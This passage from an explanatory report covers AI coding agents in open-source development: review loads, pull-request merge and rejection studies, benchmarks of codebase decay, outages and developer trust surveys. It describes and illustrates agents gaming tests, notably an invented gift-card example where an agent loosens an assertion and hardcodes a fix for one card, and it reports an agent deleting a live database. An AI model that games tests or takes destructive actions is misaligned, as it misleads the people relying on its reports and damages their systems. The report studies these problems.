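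Many agent changes receive no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 agent pull requests on GitHub and found that 61% had no review, even from another AI. This overall figure needs care because projects differ greatly in how much they review. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, about 30% of each group had at least one human reviewer.

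Agents' pull requests didn't necessarily get the same scrutiny as people's. In the projects studied, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a linter failure, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. The study includes pull requests that the projects never merged.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), which tracks agents' public activity on GitHub, reports that 44.3% of 230 merged agent pull requests from May and June 2026 had no human reviewer. The share ranged from 12.5% for Cursor to 66.7% for Claude Code. The sample is small, and the count excludes review by the pull request's author, such as when a developer reads every line in her editor before opening the pull request and merging it herself. It would also count a colleague's approval as a review even if the colleague hadn't read the code.

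Even some of the people building the models no longer read much of the code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that human review comments per line of code had fallen in leading open-source AI projects as output grew. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

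## Open-source maintainers and AI-written pull requests

A company that is short of reviewers can hire more or merge some changes without review. An open-source project, which publishes its code for anyone to use and improve, often has no money to hire anyone. It also has little control over how many pull requests it receives, because by default anyone with a GitHub account can open one on a public project. The maintainers, who decide what to merge, may be two or three volunteers working in the evenings.

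The submitter may not understand the code either. Fixing a bug used to require reading enough of the program to find it. With an agent, people can submit changes in programming languages they have never learned. In the forum thread *How do you deal with AI generated PRs?*, a contributor to the data-cleaning tool OpenRefine thinks most of the danger comes from people prompting models whose output they can't judge. The contributor also calls review a thankless time sink and admits to giving one pull request only a cursory look, partly because it came from an established contributor.

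### Six minutes of prompting and 50 of review

Suppose the example shop publishes its delivery-date function as a free library. A user reports that it promised a delivery in Edinburgh on 2 January 2026, a public holiday in Scotland but not in England. A stranger who wants to help pastes the report into an agent and asks for a fix. The agent adds two lines:

```python
if region == "Scotland" and day == date(2026, 1, 2):
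    day = next_working_day(day)
```

It also adds a test for that date, which fails on the old code and passes on the new code. CI is green, and the description says that the library now handles Scottish holidays. The maintainer tries 30 November, another Scottish holiday, and the function promises a delivery. The library needs a list of Scottish holidays, and the agent has fixed one day. These invented times show who does the work:

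| Step | Submitter | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt the agent and open the pull request | 4 minutes | 0 |
| Wait for CI, which turns green | 0 | 0 |
| Read the bug report and the change | 0 | 15 minutes |
| Try other holidays | 0 | 15 minutes |
| Explain the problem in a comment | 0 | 10 minutes |
| Paste the comment into the agent | 2 minutes | 0 |
| Review the new version, which adds 30 November as a second fixed date | 0 | 10 minutes |
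| Close the pull request and add the list herself | 0 | 25 minutes |
| **Total** | **6 minutes** | **75 minutes** |

The maintainer needed only the last 25 minutes to fix the bug, so the pull request added 50 minutes to her work. She can't tell whether the agent fitted its code to the test or took the bug report too literally, because only the submitter has the session log. According to IT Brief New Zealand, GitHub highlighted a comment from someone who asked how much time a maintainer should spend on something the submitter had spent no time on.

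People can also write incomplete fixes without AI. In *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a discussion on the software company Modular's forum, a contributor describes a pull request that capitalises only unaccented English letters. Users of other alphabets would get wrong results and report a bug, as the contributor did in 2023 for two similar functions.

### Pull request 120638

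Programs written for Microsoft's .NET platform run on dotnet/runtime, an open-source project. Many of its maintainers work for Microsoft, and only maintainers can start GitHub's Copilot coding agent there. In October 2025, one maintainer, Stephen Toub, looked through old issues on his phone during a children's birthday party and assigned more than 20 of them to the agent in about an hour.

One issue was a proposal to make .NET reject `^*` as an error in regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. In these patterns, `^` marks the start of the text and `*` means "repeated any number of times", so `^*` makes little sense, but .NET accepted it.

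The agent changed the code that reads the patterns, then edited the tests that expected `^*` to work. Toub thought the code changes were clean and minimal. But when he read the edited tests, he realised that earlier programmers had allowed these patterns on purpose. He closed both the pull request and the issue.

If the request had been right, the old tests would have been out of date, so the agent wasn't gaming the tests by changing them. Toub counts the result as useful because getting it himself would have taken several hours. But he knew the project well enough to recognise that the old tests reflected a deliberate decision. Someone new to the project could have submitted the same change as a finished fix, and the edited tests would have passed.

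Toub also describes opening nine pull requests from his phone on a flight in January 2026. He estimates that changes this complex need at least 30 to 60 minutes of review each, so he had created 5 to 9 hours of work for his colleagues. Three were still open a week later.

### Why projects turn down agents' changes

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks). The projects merged 71.5% of them overall, with rates of 84% for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for changes meant to improve performance.

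The overall merge rate mostly reflects Codex, which made 21,799 of the pull requests and had 82.6% merged. The other four agents together had 51% merged, and Copilot had the lowest rate at 43.0%. These differences don't necessarily come from the quality of the code, because people use the agents for different work in different projects. The rates also don't show how often maintainers merge pull requests from strangers, since projects' own developers use agents too.

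Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, looked at the 8,106 bug fixes in the same collection. Projects had merged 65.0%, closed 26.1% without merging and left 8.9% open. Both teams then read a sample of the rejected pull requests and recorded the main reason for each rejection:

| Main reason | Ehsani and colleagues (600, all kinds) | Alam and colleagues (326 bug fixes) |
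|---|---|---|
| Failed tests, builds or deployment | 99 (17%) | 76 (23%) |
| Wrong or incomplete code | 34 (6%) | 50 (15%) |
| Another pull request covered the work | 142 (24%) | 72 (22%) |
| No review, or closed as inactive | 228 (38%) | 45 (14%) |
| Other reasons, or no longer accessible | 97 (16%) | 83 (25%) |

Clear technical failures therefore account for less than half of the rejections in both samples. The large difference in the fourth row is probably partly due to how the teams sorted the cases. Ehsani and colleagues also balanced their sample across the five agents, so it doesn't match the full, Codex-heavy collection. In the other sample, Codex accounted for 50 of the 59 test failures.

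Even these reasons are uncertain, because maintainers often don't give one. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found a visible failure by the agent in 35.7% of 353 rejections, a workflow cause such as a duplicate in 31.2%, and no visible reason in 33.1%. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports that 67.9% of its sample had no clear reviewer feedback. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 23 rejections to problems on the AI provider's side, such as Copilot reaching a usage limit, rather than to the code.

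None of these studies measures test gaming. An agent that fails CI hasn't succeeded in gaming it, and duplicates and abandoned work are different problems. Gamed code that a reviewer caught would probably appear in the table under wrong or incomplete code, while any that nobody caught would be among the merged pull requests. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests, which is more relevant here, though METR didn't look for gaming either. Both samples also date from 2025, so current agents may fail less often.

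### Disclosure, bans and closed projects

Most projects that have written rules about AI allow it. In September 2026, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) reported 281 AI policies among the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Of these policies, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbade it.

Projects that allow AI-written contributions usually set conditions. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026) found 118 AI policies in 1,000 popular repositories. Of these, 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 74% required a human to be involved in the contribution. For example, the terminal program Ghostty required contributors in January 2026 to say how much of a change involved AI, according to TechIssuesToday.

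Passing tests doesn't help a submitter who has broken such a rule. *Rejection diary AI policies and the future of contribution* (alm0stsurely, 2026) describes two pull requests that maintainers closed in April. One was a one-line fix for a bug that made text disappear in Rich, a library for formatting terminal text. All 957 existing tests passed, but the maintainer closed it for violating the project's AI policy. The maintainer of the calendar library icalendar closed the other and told the submitter to discuss the issue to understand it. The submitter insists that both fixes were sound, and they may be, but maintainers also need someone who can answer questions about the change, and they may have to look after the code for years.

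A few projects have stopped taking code from outsiders. In January 2026 the drawing tool tldraw announced that it would automatically close pull requests from outside contributors. Open Source Ready's *Death by a Thousand AI Pull Requests* quotes tldraw's founder, Steve Ruiz, who conceded that some AI-generated submissions were "formally correct" but wrote that most misunderstood the codebase or came with misleading context, and that the contributors rarely followed up. In *Stay away from my trash!* (Ruiz, 2026), he says that he writes code with AI tools himself and that the project already accepts such code. Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* quotes him asking why he would want someone else to write the code if writing it is the easy part.

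Ruiz reaffirmed the rule five months later, according to Latent Space's *PR Not Welcome*. Shigeoka (2026) reports in *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* that the web browser project Ladybird stopped accepting public pull requests on 5 June 2026. Shigeoka also lists the repository for OpenAI's Codex among the projects that closed or narrowed access.

### The end of curl's paid bug reports

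The best-known reaction to AI submissions was curl's decision to stop paying for reports of security flaws. Curl is a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, and its program, which began in April 2019, paid out more than $100,000. According to Danjou, fewer than 5% of reports were turning out to be real by the time the program closed, and the team once received seven reports in 16 hours.

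Before curl stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, tried milder measures, which he described in a talk covered by the Linux news site LWN. A form asked people reporting bugs whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Curl banned users, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. LWN's *Stenberg* quotes him on the "serious mental toll" of the false reports and the time it took to disprove them. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reported that people could still submit bugs through GitHub, without payment.

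Stenberg mainly blames people, because AI makes reports easy to submit and the reward gave people a reason to submit them in the hope of being paid. He also knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Reports to curl have improved a lot since about March 2026.

### GitHub's controls, and what they can't stop

GitHub has given maintainers several new ways to limit submissions. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced two in February. A project can switch pull requests off, or accept them only from collaborators, who have permission to change its code. In April, GitHub (2026) began showing each contributor's role in the list of pull requests, and let moderators label hidden comments "Low Quality". In June it let projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open,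 according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026). Since 29 June, projects have also been able to restrict new issues to collaborators, according to GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026).

Limits on outside contributors are an appropriate response to mass submission, which can happen even if training has introduced no faults in the model. Suppose 30 people each ask a perfect agent to fix the same bug. All 30 pull requests are correct, but the maintainer can merge only one. Checking and closing the other 29 at 10 minutes each takes her nearly five hours.

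The same limits don't prevent test gaming by a collaborator's agent. If the maintainer of the delivery library asked an agent for the Scottish fix herself, she could get the same two lines, and no setting on GitHub would block them. The two problems can also combine when a submitter who can't read the code sees the tests pass and concludes that a gamed fix is ready to send.

### What maintainers gain from agents

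The dotnet/runtime project has published some of the most detailed figures on AI-written work that maintainers asked for. Between May 2025 and March 2026, the Copilot agent opened 878 pull requests there. Excluding those still open, maintainers merged 67.9%, compared with 79.7% for outside contributors and 87.1% for Microsoft employees. They later reverted 3 of the 535 merged agent changes (0.6%) and 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%), too few reverts to show a difference between the groups.

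Toub credits the agent with work that would otherwise have waited for years. Of its pull requests linked to an issue, 20% addressed one that was more than two years old. One pull request fixed a subtle bug in code he knew less well, where he might have needed a day to find the cause. The fix was one line long, and he reviewed it in five minutes. The agent did best at removing old code, where 84.7% of its decided pull requests were merged.

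Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot, so it has an interest in a favourable account, but Toub acknowledges drawbacks. People added their own commits to 52% of the merged agent pull requests, compared with about 10% of merged human ones. He also warns that the agent sometimes writes tests that treat an existing bug as correct behaviour.

His figures also show that the working environment can matter a lot. In the first month, maintainers merged only 41.7% of the agent's decided pull requests. Network restrictions had stopped the agent from downloading the packages it needed, so it submitted code it had never compiled or tested. The merge rate was 38.1% for pull requests from before the team began to fix the setup and 69% for later ones. Toub attributes most of the improvement to the preparation, though he says newer models also helped over the ten months.

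## What happens to the codebase over time

Toub warns that agents sometimes write tests around an existing bug, which matters most to whoever changes the code next. A later agent usually knows a project only from its files, so it can easily mistake a weakened test or a silent fallback for a deliberate decision.

### Four changes to a gift-card module

Suppose the example shop sells gift cards. When a customer uses a £20 card for a £30 purchase, the program should empty the card and charge the customer the other £10. A test makes this purchase and then checks that the card's balance is zero.

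A developer asks an agent to let customers combine gift cards with discount codes. The agent rewrites the payment function and loses the line that limits the payment to what is on the card. The £30 purchase now takes the balance to −£10, the customer pays nothing more, and the test fails. The agent loosens the test:

```python
# before
assert card.balance == 0

# after
assert card.balance <= 0
```

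Mutation testing would have exposed the loosened assertion, but nobody runs it. From now on, nothing stops customers from overspending.

The second request is for a page that shows customers their balance. The shop's test data, which comes from real orders, now includes card 104, with a balance of −£10. The page crashes on this card because the shop's price display rejects negative amounts. The agent adds a fallback that shows any negative balance as zero. Customers who have overspent see £0, which is what they expect.

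Next, the accountant wants a monthly total of the unspent money on all cards. The test uses three cards, with balances of £50, £20 and −£10, and expects £60. The agent adds up the balances that customers see and gets £70. It gets the test to pass with a special case:

```python
def unspent_money(cards):
    total = sum(visible_balance(card) for card in cards)
    if any(card.number == 104 for card in cards):
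        total -= 10
    return total
```

The total will be wrong whenever any other card is overspent.

A month later, another developer asks a new agent to let customers top up their cards. The agent finds a test that allows negative balances, a page that shows them as zero and a report that corrects for one of them. It reasonably concludes that the shop gives its customers an overdraft. It subtracts the debt from each top-up, describes the overdraft in the documentation, and adds a test in which a customer spends £30 on a £20 card, tops it up by £20 and has a balance of £10. A customer who has overspent by £10 now sees a balance of £0, pays £20 and gets £10 to spend.

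The fourth agent hasn't gamed anything. Its tests check the behaviour it believes the shop wants, and it can honestly report that they pass. After the first change, a programmer could have repaired the fault by restoring one line and one character. If she restores the same line now, the top-up test fails, and the documentation supports the test. She also has to decide what to do about every card with a negative balance, because the fault now affects customers' records as well as the code.

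### How one missed mistake affects the next request

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured this kind of spread in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. Each request started a new conversation, so the agent's only record of its earlier work was the code. Hidden tests graded its work on every request, but the agent did not receive the results.

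The ten models completed between 66% and 84% of the individual requests, but on average only 51% of attempts at a chain ended with a program that passed every hidden test. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 66.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released four months earlier, did worst, at 39.2%.

A request that follows a failure may simply be harder, so the researchers also gave agents the same requests on the original developers' code. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they built on code with an unnoticed mistake than when they built on the developers' code. They later fixed only 14% to 33% of the test failures.

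The same experiments are some of the best evidence that agents' code doesn't have to get worse over time. When all the earlier work had passed its hidden tests, agents did nearly as well on code written by agents as on code written by people. The average difference was one percentage point, and no model lost more than four. The harm also disappeared once an agent fixed its mistake.

These were mostly ordinary mistakes, since the agents couldn't see the hidden tests and so couldn't fit their code to them. For nine of the ten models, the most common mistake was breaking something the request hadn't mentioned. A gamed change that leaves a similar fault should do at least as much damage. It may do more if the agent weakened a test, because that removes a warning a later agent might have noticed.

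*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested agents on larger jobs of 5 to 15 steps, with a budget of at least two hours per step. Agents passed 70.2% of steps after a passed step, but only 14.1% after a failed one. This gap exaggerates the damage from earlier faults, partly because some jobs are hard throughout. Most of the graders also retest old features, so one unrepaired fault can cause several steps in a row to fail.

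One of their cases closely resembles the fourth gift-card change. An agent using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw a program return NaN ("not a number") where the documentation called for 0. It accepted the wrong value because the previous release also returned it, and stopped with more than three hours left.

As models improve, more of their failures may come in later changes to the code. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), weaker agents tended to miss early requirements, while the strongest more often failed when they had to correct earlier work or keep old features working.

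### Code that works but gets harder to change

A program can also become harder to change while still giving the right answers. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having agents write programs from scratch and then extend them as the requirements grew. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages, called checkpoints, add more programming languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic fixes. An agent that built its first version entirely around Python has to redesign it or keep adding exceptions.

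The benchmark now has 36 problems and 196 checkpoints. The first version had 20 problems and 93 checkpoints, according to TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality*.

The researchers use two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a function, which goes up by one with each `if`:

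mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose the gift-card module has a 100-line payment function with a complexity of 20, which gives it a mass of 200. Two helper functions each have 16 lines and a complexity of 5, which gives each a mass of 20. Erosion is 200/240, or 83%. If a programmer split the payment function into several simple ones, erosion would fall to zero.

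| | Agents' code | 473 open-source Python projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Average structural erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Histories in which erosion increased | 77% | 53% |

The first version compared agents with 48 projects and found a similar gap in verbosity (2.2 times, compared with 2.3 now).

In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, which one small helper function could have replaced. Orlanski called agents "exceptionally lazy" about extending their programs because they don't reorganise old code when they should.

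None of these results measures gaming, because the agents never saw the tests. Verbosity and erosion measure the design of the code. A special case like the one for card 104 would increase erosion because it adds a branch, but so would a legitimate rule about expired cards.

The solve rates measure whether the programs work. No model solved any problem from start to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, or 28.1% when tests from earlier checkpoints are excluded. The best score in the first version was 17.2%. In October 2026, GPT-5.5 still led the leaderboard on *SlopCode Bench*, a page run by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's funders. The leaderboard included no newer models, so the results don't show how well current models design software.

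It is also unclear how much the untidy code matters. Erosion had almost no correlation with whether the next checkpoint passed (−0.018) and a weak correlation with its cost (0.167). This fits Cuadron and Gupta's finding that agents can build on other agents' code if it is correct. People may find such code harder to work with than agents do, but the benchmark didn't test that.

The comparison with human projects isn't quite fair either, because each checkpoint adds a major feature to a new program, while many of the human projects are mature. The human projects changed little as AI coding tools spread. In the 321 with enough history before and after January 2024, median verbosity rose by 0.2 percentage points and median erosion by 1.4. The researchers don't know how much AI each project used.

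Asking GPT-5.5 for cleaner code, with a list of bad habits to avoid, reduced its average erosion from 49% to 21%, but also reduced the share of checkpoints where it passed every test from 14.8% to 9.2%. Most models' code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

The most detailed evidence from real projects comes from *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), by He, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They matched 806 GitHub projects that had added a settings file for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't, then compared how the two groups changed.

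For example, suppose warnings rise from 100 to 150 in the projects with Cursor, and from 100 to 115 in the others over the same months. The estimated effect of Cursor is then a increase in warnings of about 30% (150/115). This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that warnings would have grown at the same rate in both groups without Cursor, which is plausible because the groups had similar trends before adoption.

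| Measure | Average effect of adopting Cursor | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) | Rose only in the first two months |
| Lines of code added | +28.6% | Rose only in the first two months |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30.3% | Persisted |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Persisted |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) | No clear effect |

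The last three rows show that the projects had more warnings and more complexity six months after adoption, when the extra speed had gone. Most of the increase came from having more code. After the researchers accounted for the projects' size and pace, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9%.

The added complexity probably slowed later work. In the researchers' model, doubling a project's complexity cut the lines of code added the next month by 64.5%. But complexity would have had to triple to cancel Cursor's effect on speed, so it can't fully explain the slowdown. The researchers also suspect that many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, got frustrated and stopped using it.

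They also suggest that models write needlessly complicated code because training rewards passing tests more than readability. That's possible, but the study didn't examine training or look for weakened tests. A settings file also shows only that somebody tried Cursor, and the models available at the time were much weaker than today's. The newer records from the company that doubled its output are more reassuring because its revert rate stayed flat, though this sort of gradual decline may not show up in reverts.

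### More code without as much more software

If faults and complexity slow later work, some of the time agents save should be lost before software reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked for losses between writing code and releasing it, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched developers who had started using AI tools with similar ones who hadn't.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete tools raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% increase in coding led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports a 741% increase in lines of code and puts the rise in releases at 20%. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

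Releases rose by 30%, far less than commits did. Test gaming could explain some of the gap, because developers can't release code that only appears to work. The human bottlenecks that the researchers blame could also explain it, since people still have to decide what to build, review it and find users for it. The rise in releases is still substantial.

### Amazon's outages

In March 2026, Amazon held a "deep dive" meeting after several outages of its website and app. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, a Fortune article (Nolan, 2026), reviews the evidence that AI was partly to blame. CNBC and the Financial Times saw internal documents that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference to AI had disappeared from the document before the meeting.

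Amazon replied that this was a regular weekly operations meeting and that only one of the incidents involved AI. It said that even in that incident "the cause was unrelated to AI", and that its systems had let an engineering team's error affect more than it should have. The Financial Times also reported that Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, had an outage in December after engineers let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Amazon attributed that outage to "user error".

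Amazon therefore accepts that AI was involved in one of the website and app incidents but denies that it was the cause. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because an agent can make a bad change and a poorly protected system can let it spread. The reference may be missing because Amazon corrected a mistake or because it wanted to avoid embarrassment. Nothing in Nolan's article suggests that an agent weakened or special-cased a test, and "AI-assisted" can mean anything from one suggested line to a whole program.

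The loss in the article's headline has a clearer cause. It happened because a coding agent had too much access and the wrong settings, not because the agent gamed anything. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when it deleted the live database, which held years of course data. A setup mistake on his new laptop had caused the software to misidentify the real system. He recovered the data with help from Amazon Web Services and said he had relied too much on the agent.

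David Loker of CodeRabbit, which makes code-review software, gave Nolan an example closer to the gift-card module. An AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about CodeRabbit's system. The code might have passed a quick review, but releasing it would have crashed the company's database. If a failure like this had begun with a gamed test several changes earlier, engineers reporting on the outage would probably name only the last change.

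## What surveys show about developers' trust

A gamed test does the most harm when the developer trusts the agent's output, which in this section means relying on it without checking it. Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the output is right, so that a developer relies on the agent for work it nearly always gets right and checks work it often gets wrong.

Surveys measure something slightly different. They ask developers what they think of AI output, and people don't always act on what they think.

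### Two developers and 50 changes

Suppose Maya and Tom both work on the example shop. An agent gives each of them 50 changes a month, of which five are wrong. Maya says in a survey that she highly distrusts AI output, but she has a release every Friday, so she checks 10 changes and merges the other 40 as soon as CI passes. Tom says he somewhat trusts AI output, and he checks 40.

If they choose changes to check at random, and a check always finds any fault, Maya lets through an average of four wrong changes a month and Tom one. Maya is the sceptic according to the survey, but she relies on the agent four times as often as Tom does.

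Neither of them is well calibrated. Suppose 30 of the changes only reword text on the website, which the agent never gets wrong, and all five wrong changes are among the 20 that deal with payments. Tom could catch all five by checking just those 20, half as many as he checks now.

Test gaming makes it harder for developers to calibrate their trust, because they judge an agent's reliability mainly by the mistakes they notice. If Maya's four missed faults stay hidden for months, she sees one mistake in 50 changes and may conclude that the agent is wrong 2% of the time, when the true rate is 10%.

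### Stack Overflow's 2025 survey

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs the best-known survey. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives 49,009 responses for the 2025 edition, which ran from 29 May to 23 June. Stack Overflow (2025) asked how much people trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their development work, and 33,244 answered:

| Answer | Everyone | Learning to code | Over 10 years' experience |
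|---|---|---|---|
| Highly trust | 3.1% | 6.1% | 2.5% |
| Somewhat trust | 29.6% | 31.3% | 28.6% |
| Somewhat distrust | 26.1% | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Highly distrust | 19.6% | 19.7% | 20.7% |

The widely quoted totals of 33% who trust AI output and 46% who distrust it combine four answers. Those answers add up to 78%, so the remaining respondents, roughly a fifth, presumably chose neither trust nor distrust.

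In the same survey, 84% said they used AI tools or planned to. Current users made up 78.5% of respondents, and daily users 47.1%.

The 33% figure combines people with very different experience of AI tools. According to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 49% of daily users trusted AI in 2025, compared with 30% of weekly users. If the same people answered the questions about trust and frequency of use, only about 12% of everyone else trusted it, and most of that group didn't use AI tools at all. Regular use may teach people where the tools are reliable, but it is at least as likely that people who find them unreliable stop using them.

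The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) reports that trust in AI tools fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, and Shein's TechRepublic article *Stack Overflow* (2025) reports that distrust rose from 31% to 46%. But about 44% of daily and weekly users combined trusted the tools in 2025, almost the same as the overall figure for 2024. If fewer non-users answered the trust question in 2024, much of the drop could come from a change in who answered.

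The most common frustration was AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", which 66% of respondents selected. Respondents also said that debugging AI-generated code takes more time (45.2%) and that it is hard to understand how or why the code works (16.3%). Only 4% reported no problems. Nearly a quarter selected "I don't use AI tools regularly", so as many as 86% of regular users may have encountered almost-right solutions.

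A much smaller survey found a similar mix of use and distrust. Of the 1,095 developers who responded to a survey by the team behind Solidity, a programming language for blockchain software, 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% distrusted the output.

### What changed in 2026

Stack Overflow's next survey (2026) received 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that the survey ran between 23 June and 5 August and that almost half of respondents trusted AI when they could easily verify its work. Only 6.6% trusted it for important decisions.

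The 2025 question was about how much people trusted AI output, while these answers are about when they trust it, so the change from 33% to almost half doesn't show that trust rose. Someone who highly distrusted AI in 2025 could truthfully say in 2026 that she trusts it when she can check its output.

Trusting an agent only after checking its work is hardly trust by this section's definition. The policy is sensible, but how well it works depends on the check. If "easy to verify" means that the tests pass, a model that games the tests can pass the check these developers rely on without writing correct code.

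The 2025 and 2026 figures for use aren't directly comparable either. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow used to ask about AI tools "in your development process". In 2026 it asked about tools or agents "in your role at work" and had respondents select the kinds they used. It also stopped asking whether people were developers by profession. The share who used no AI tools was 21.5% in 2025 and, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, 17.2% in 2026. Use probably grew, but the new wording could account for some of the difference.

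Both surveys rely on volunteers. Stack Overflow recruits its respondents mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, so developers who now take all their questions to an agent are less likely to see the invitation.

### DORA's survey points the other way

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys developers and others who work in software, including product managers and executives. Its 2025 survey asked how much they had trusted "the quality of AI-generated output at work" in the last three months, according to DORA's *Survey Questions* (2025). Global Finance's *Developers On AI* quotes a Google director's breakdown of the answers: 4% chose "a great deal", 20% "a lot", 23% "a little" and 7% "not at all". That leaves about 46% for the middle option, "somewhat".

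DORA's results can show high or low trust in AI output, depending on whether "somewhat" counts as trust. If it does, as in Stack Overflow's "somewhat trust", 70% of respondents trusted AI output, compared with 24% if it doesn't.

Google Cloud (2025) reports that 90% of respondents to its DORA survey used AI at work and that 30% had little or no trust in the code it generates. TechTarget (2025) reports that 39.2% had little or no trust in 2024, so distrust fell by about nine percentage points in the DORA survey in the same year that it rose by 15 points in Stack Overflow's. The surveys reached different people and asked different questions, and together their results are poor evidence of a general collapse in trust.

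TechTarget also reports that the share with at least some trust fell from 87.9% in 2024 to 70%, but these figures can't be compared. The 2024 shares for trust and distrust add up to 127%, so the two groups must overlap.

### Sonar's 96% and 48%

The survey most directly relevant to checking code comes from Sonar, which sells code-checking tools and so benefits when developers worry about code. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) reports 1,149 responses, collected throughout October 2025. All respondents had used AI at work in the previous year, according to *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT.

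Sonar found that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always check AI-assisted code before committing it. The 96% includes people who think well of AI, since a careful developer wouldn't fully trust a colleague's code either. The 52% who don't always check may still check most of the time.

ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* reports that fewer than half of developers review AI code before committing it, but the survey found that fewer than half always do. The omission matters because the other 52% may still review many of their changes. If everyone in the survey commits the same number of changes and the 52% check nine in ten of theirs, about 5% of all changes go in unchecked. If they check half, 26% do.

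Sonar also found that 61% of respondents agree that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. Reviewers would see this if agents were fitting code to tests, but also if agents were making ordinary mistakes in tidy code. A minority (38%) say AI code takes more effort to review than code from colleagues.

Perforce (2026), another software vendor, reached a much more cheerful result from 820 technology professionals, 54% of whom held top executive posts. Set next to the others, it shows how much the answer depends on whom a survey asks and what it asks them:

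| Survey | Who answered | What they expressed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar, 2025 | Developers who had used AI at work | Full trust that AI code is functionally correct | 4% |
| DORA, 2025 | People in many software jobs | "A lot" or "a great deal" of trust in quality | 24% |
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | Volunteers, including non-users | Some or high trust in accuracy | 33% |
| Perforce, 2026 | Mostly executives | Confidence in AI outputs | 77% |

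### Why developers use tools they distrust

Developers can use coding agents heavily while trusting them little. Suppose a function takes an hour to write by hand. An agent drafts it in 5 minutes, the developer spends 20 minutes checking it, and 30% of the time she needs another 40 minutes to fix it. The average is 5 + 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 37 minutes, so she saves 23 minutes per function without relying on unchecked code. If she skips the check, she saves 55 minutes, but she or someone else has to deal with the faults later.

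In JetBrains' 2026 survey of 28,945 developers, 76% of regular AI users said they coded faster, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026). But 58% spent more time reviewing AI output, and 42% spent more time correcting or rewriting it.

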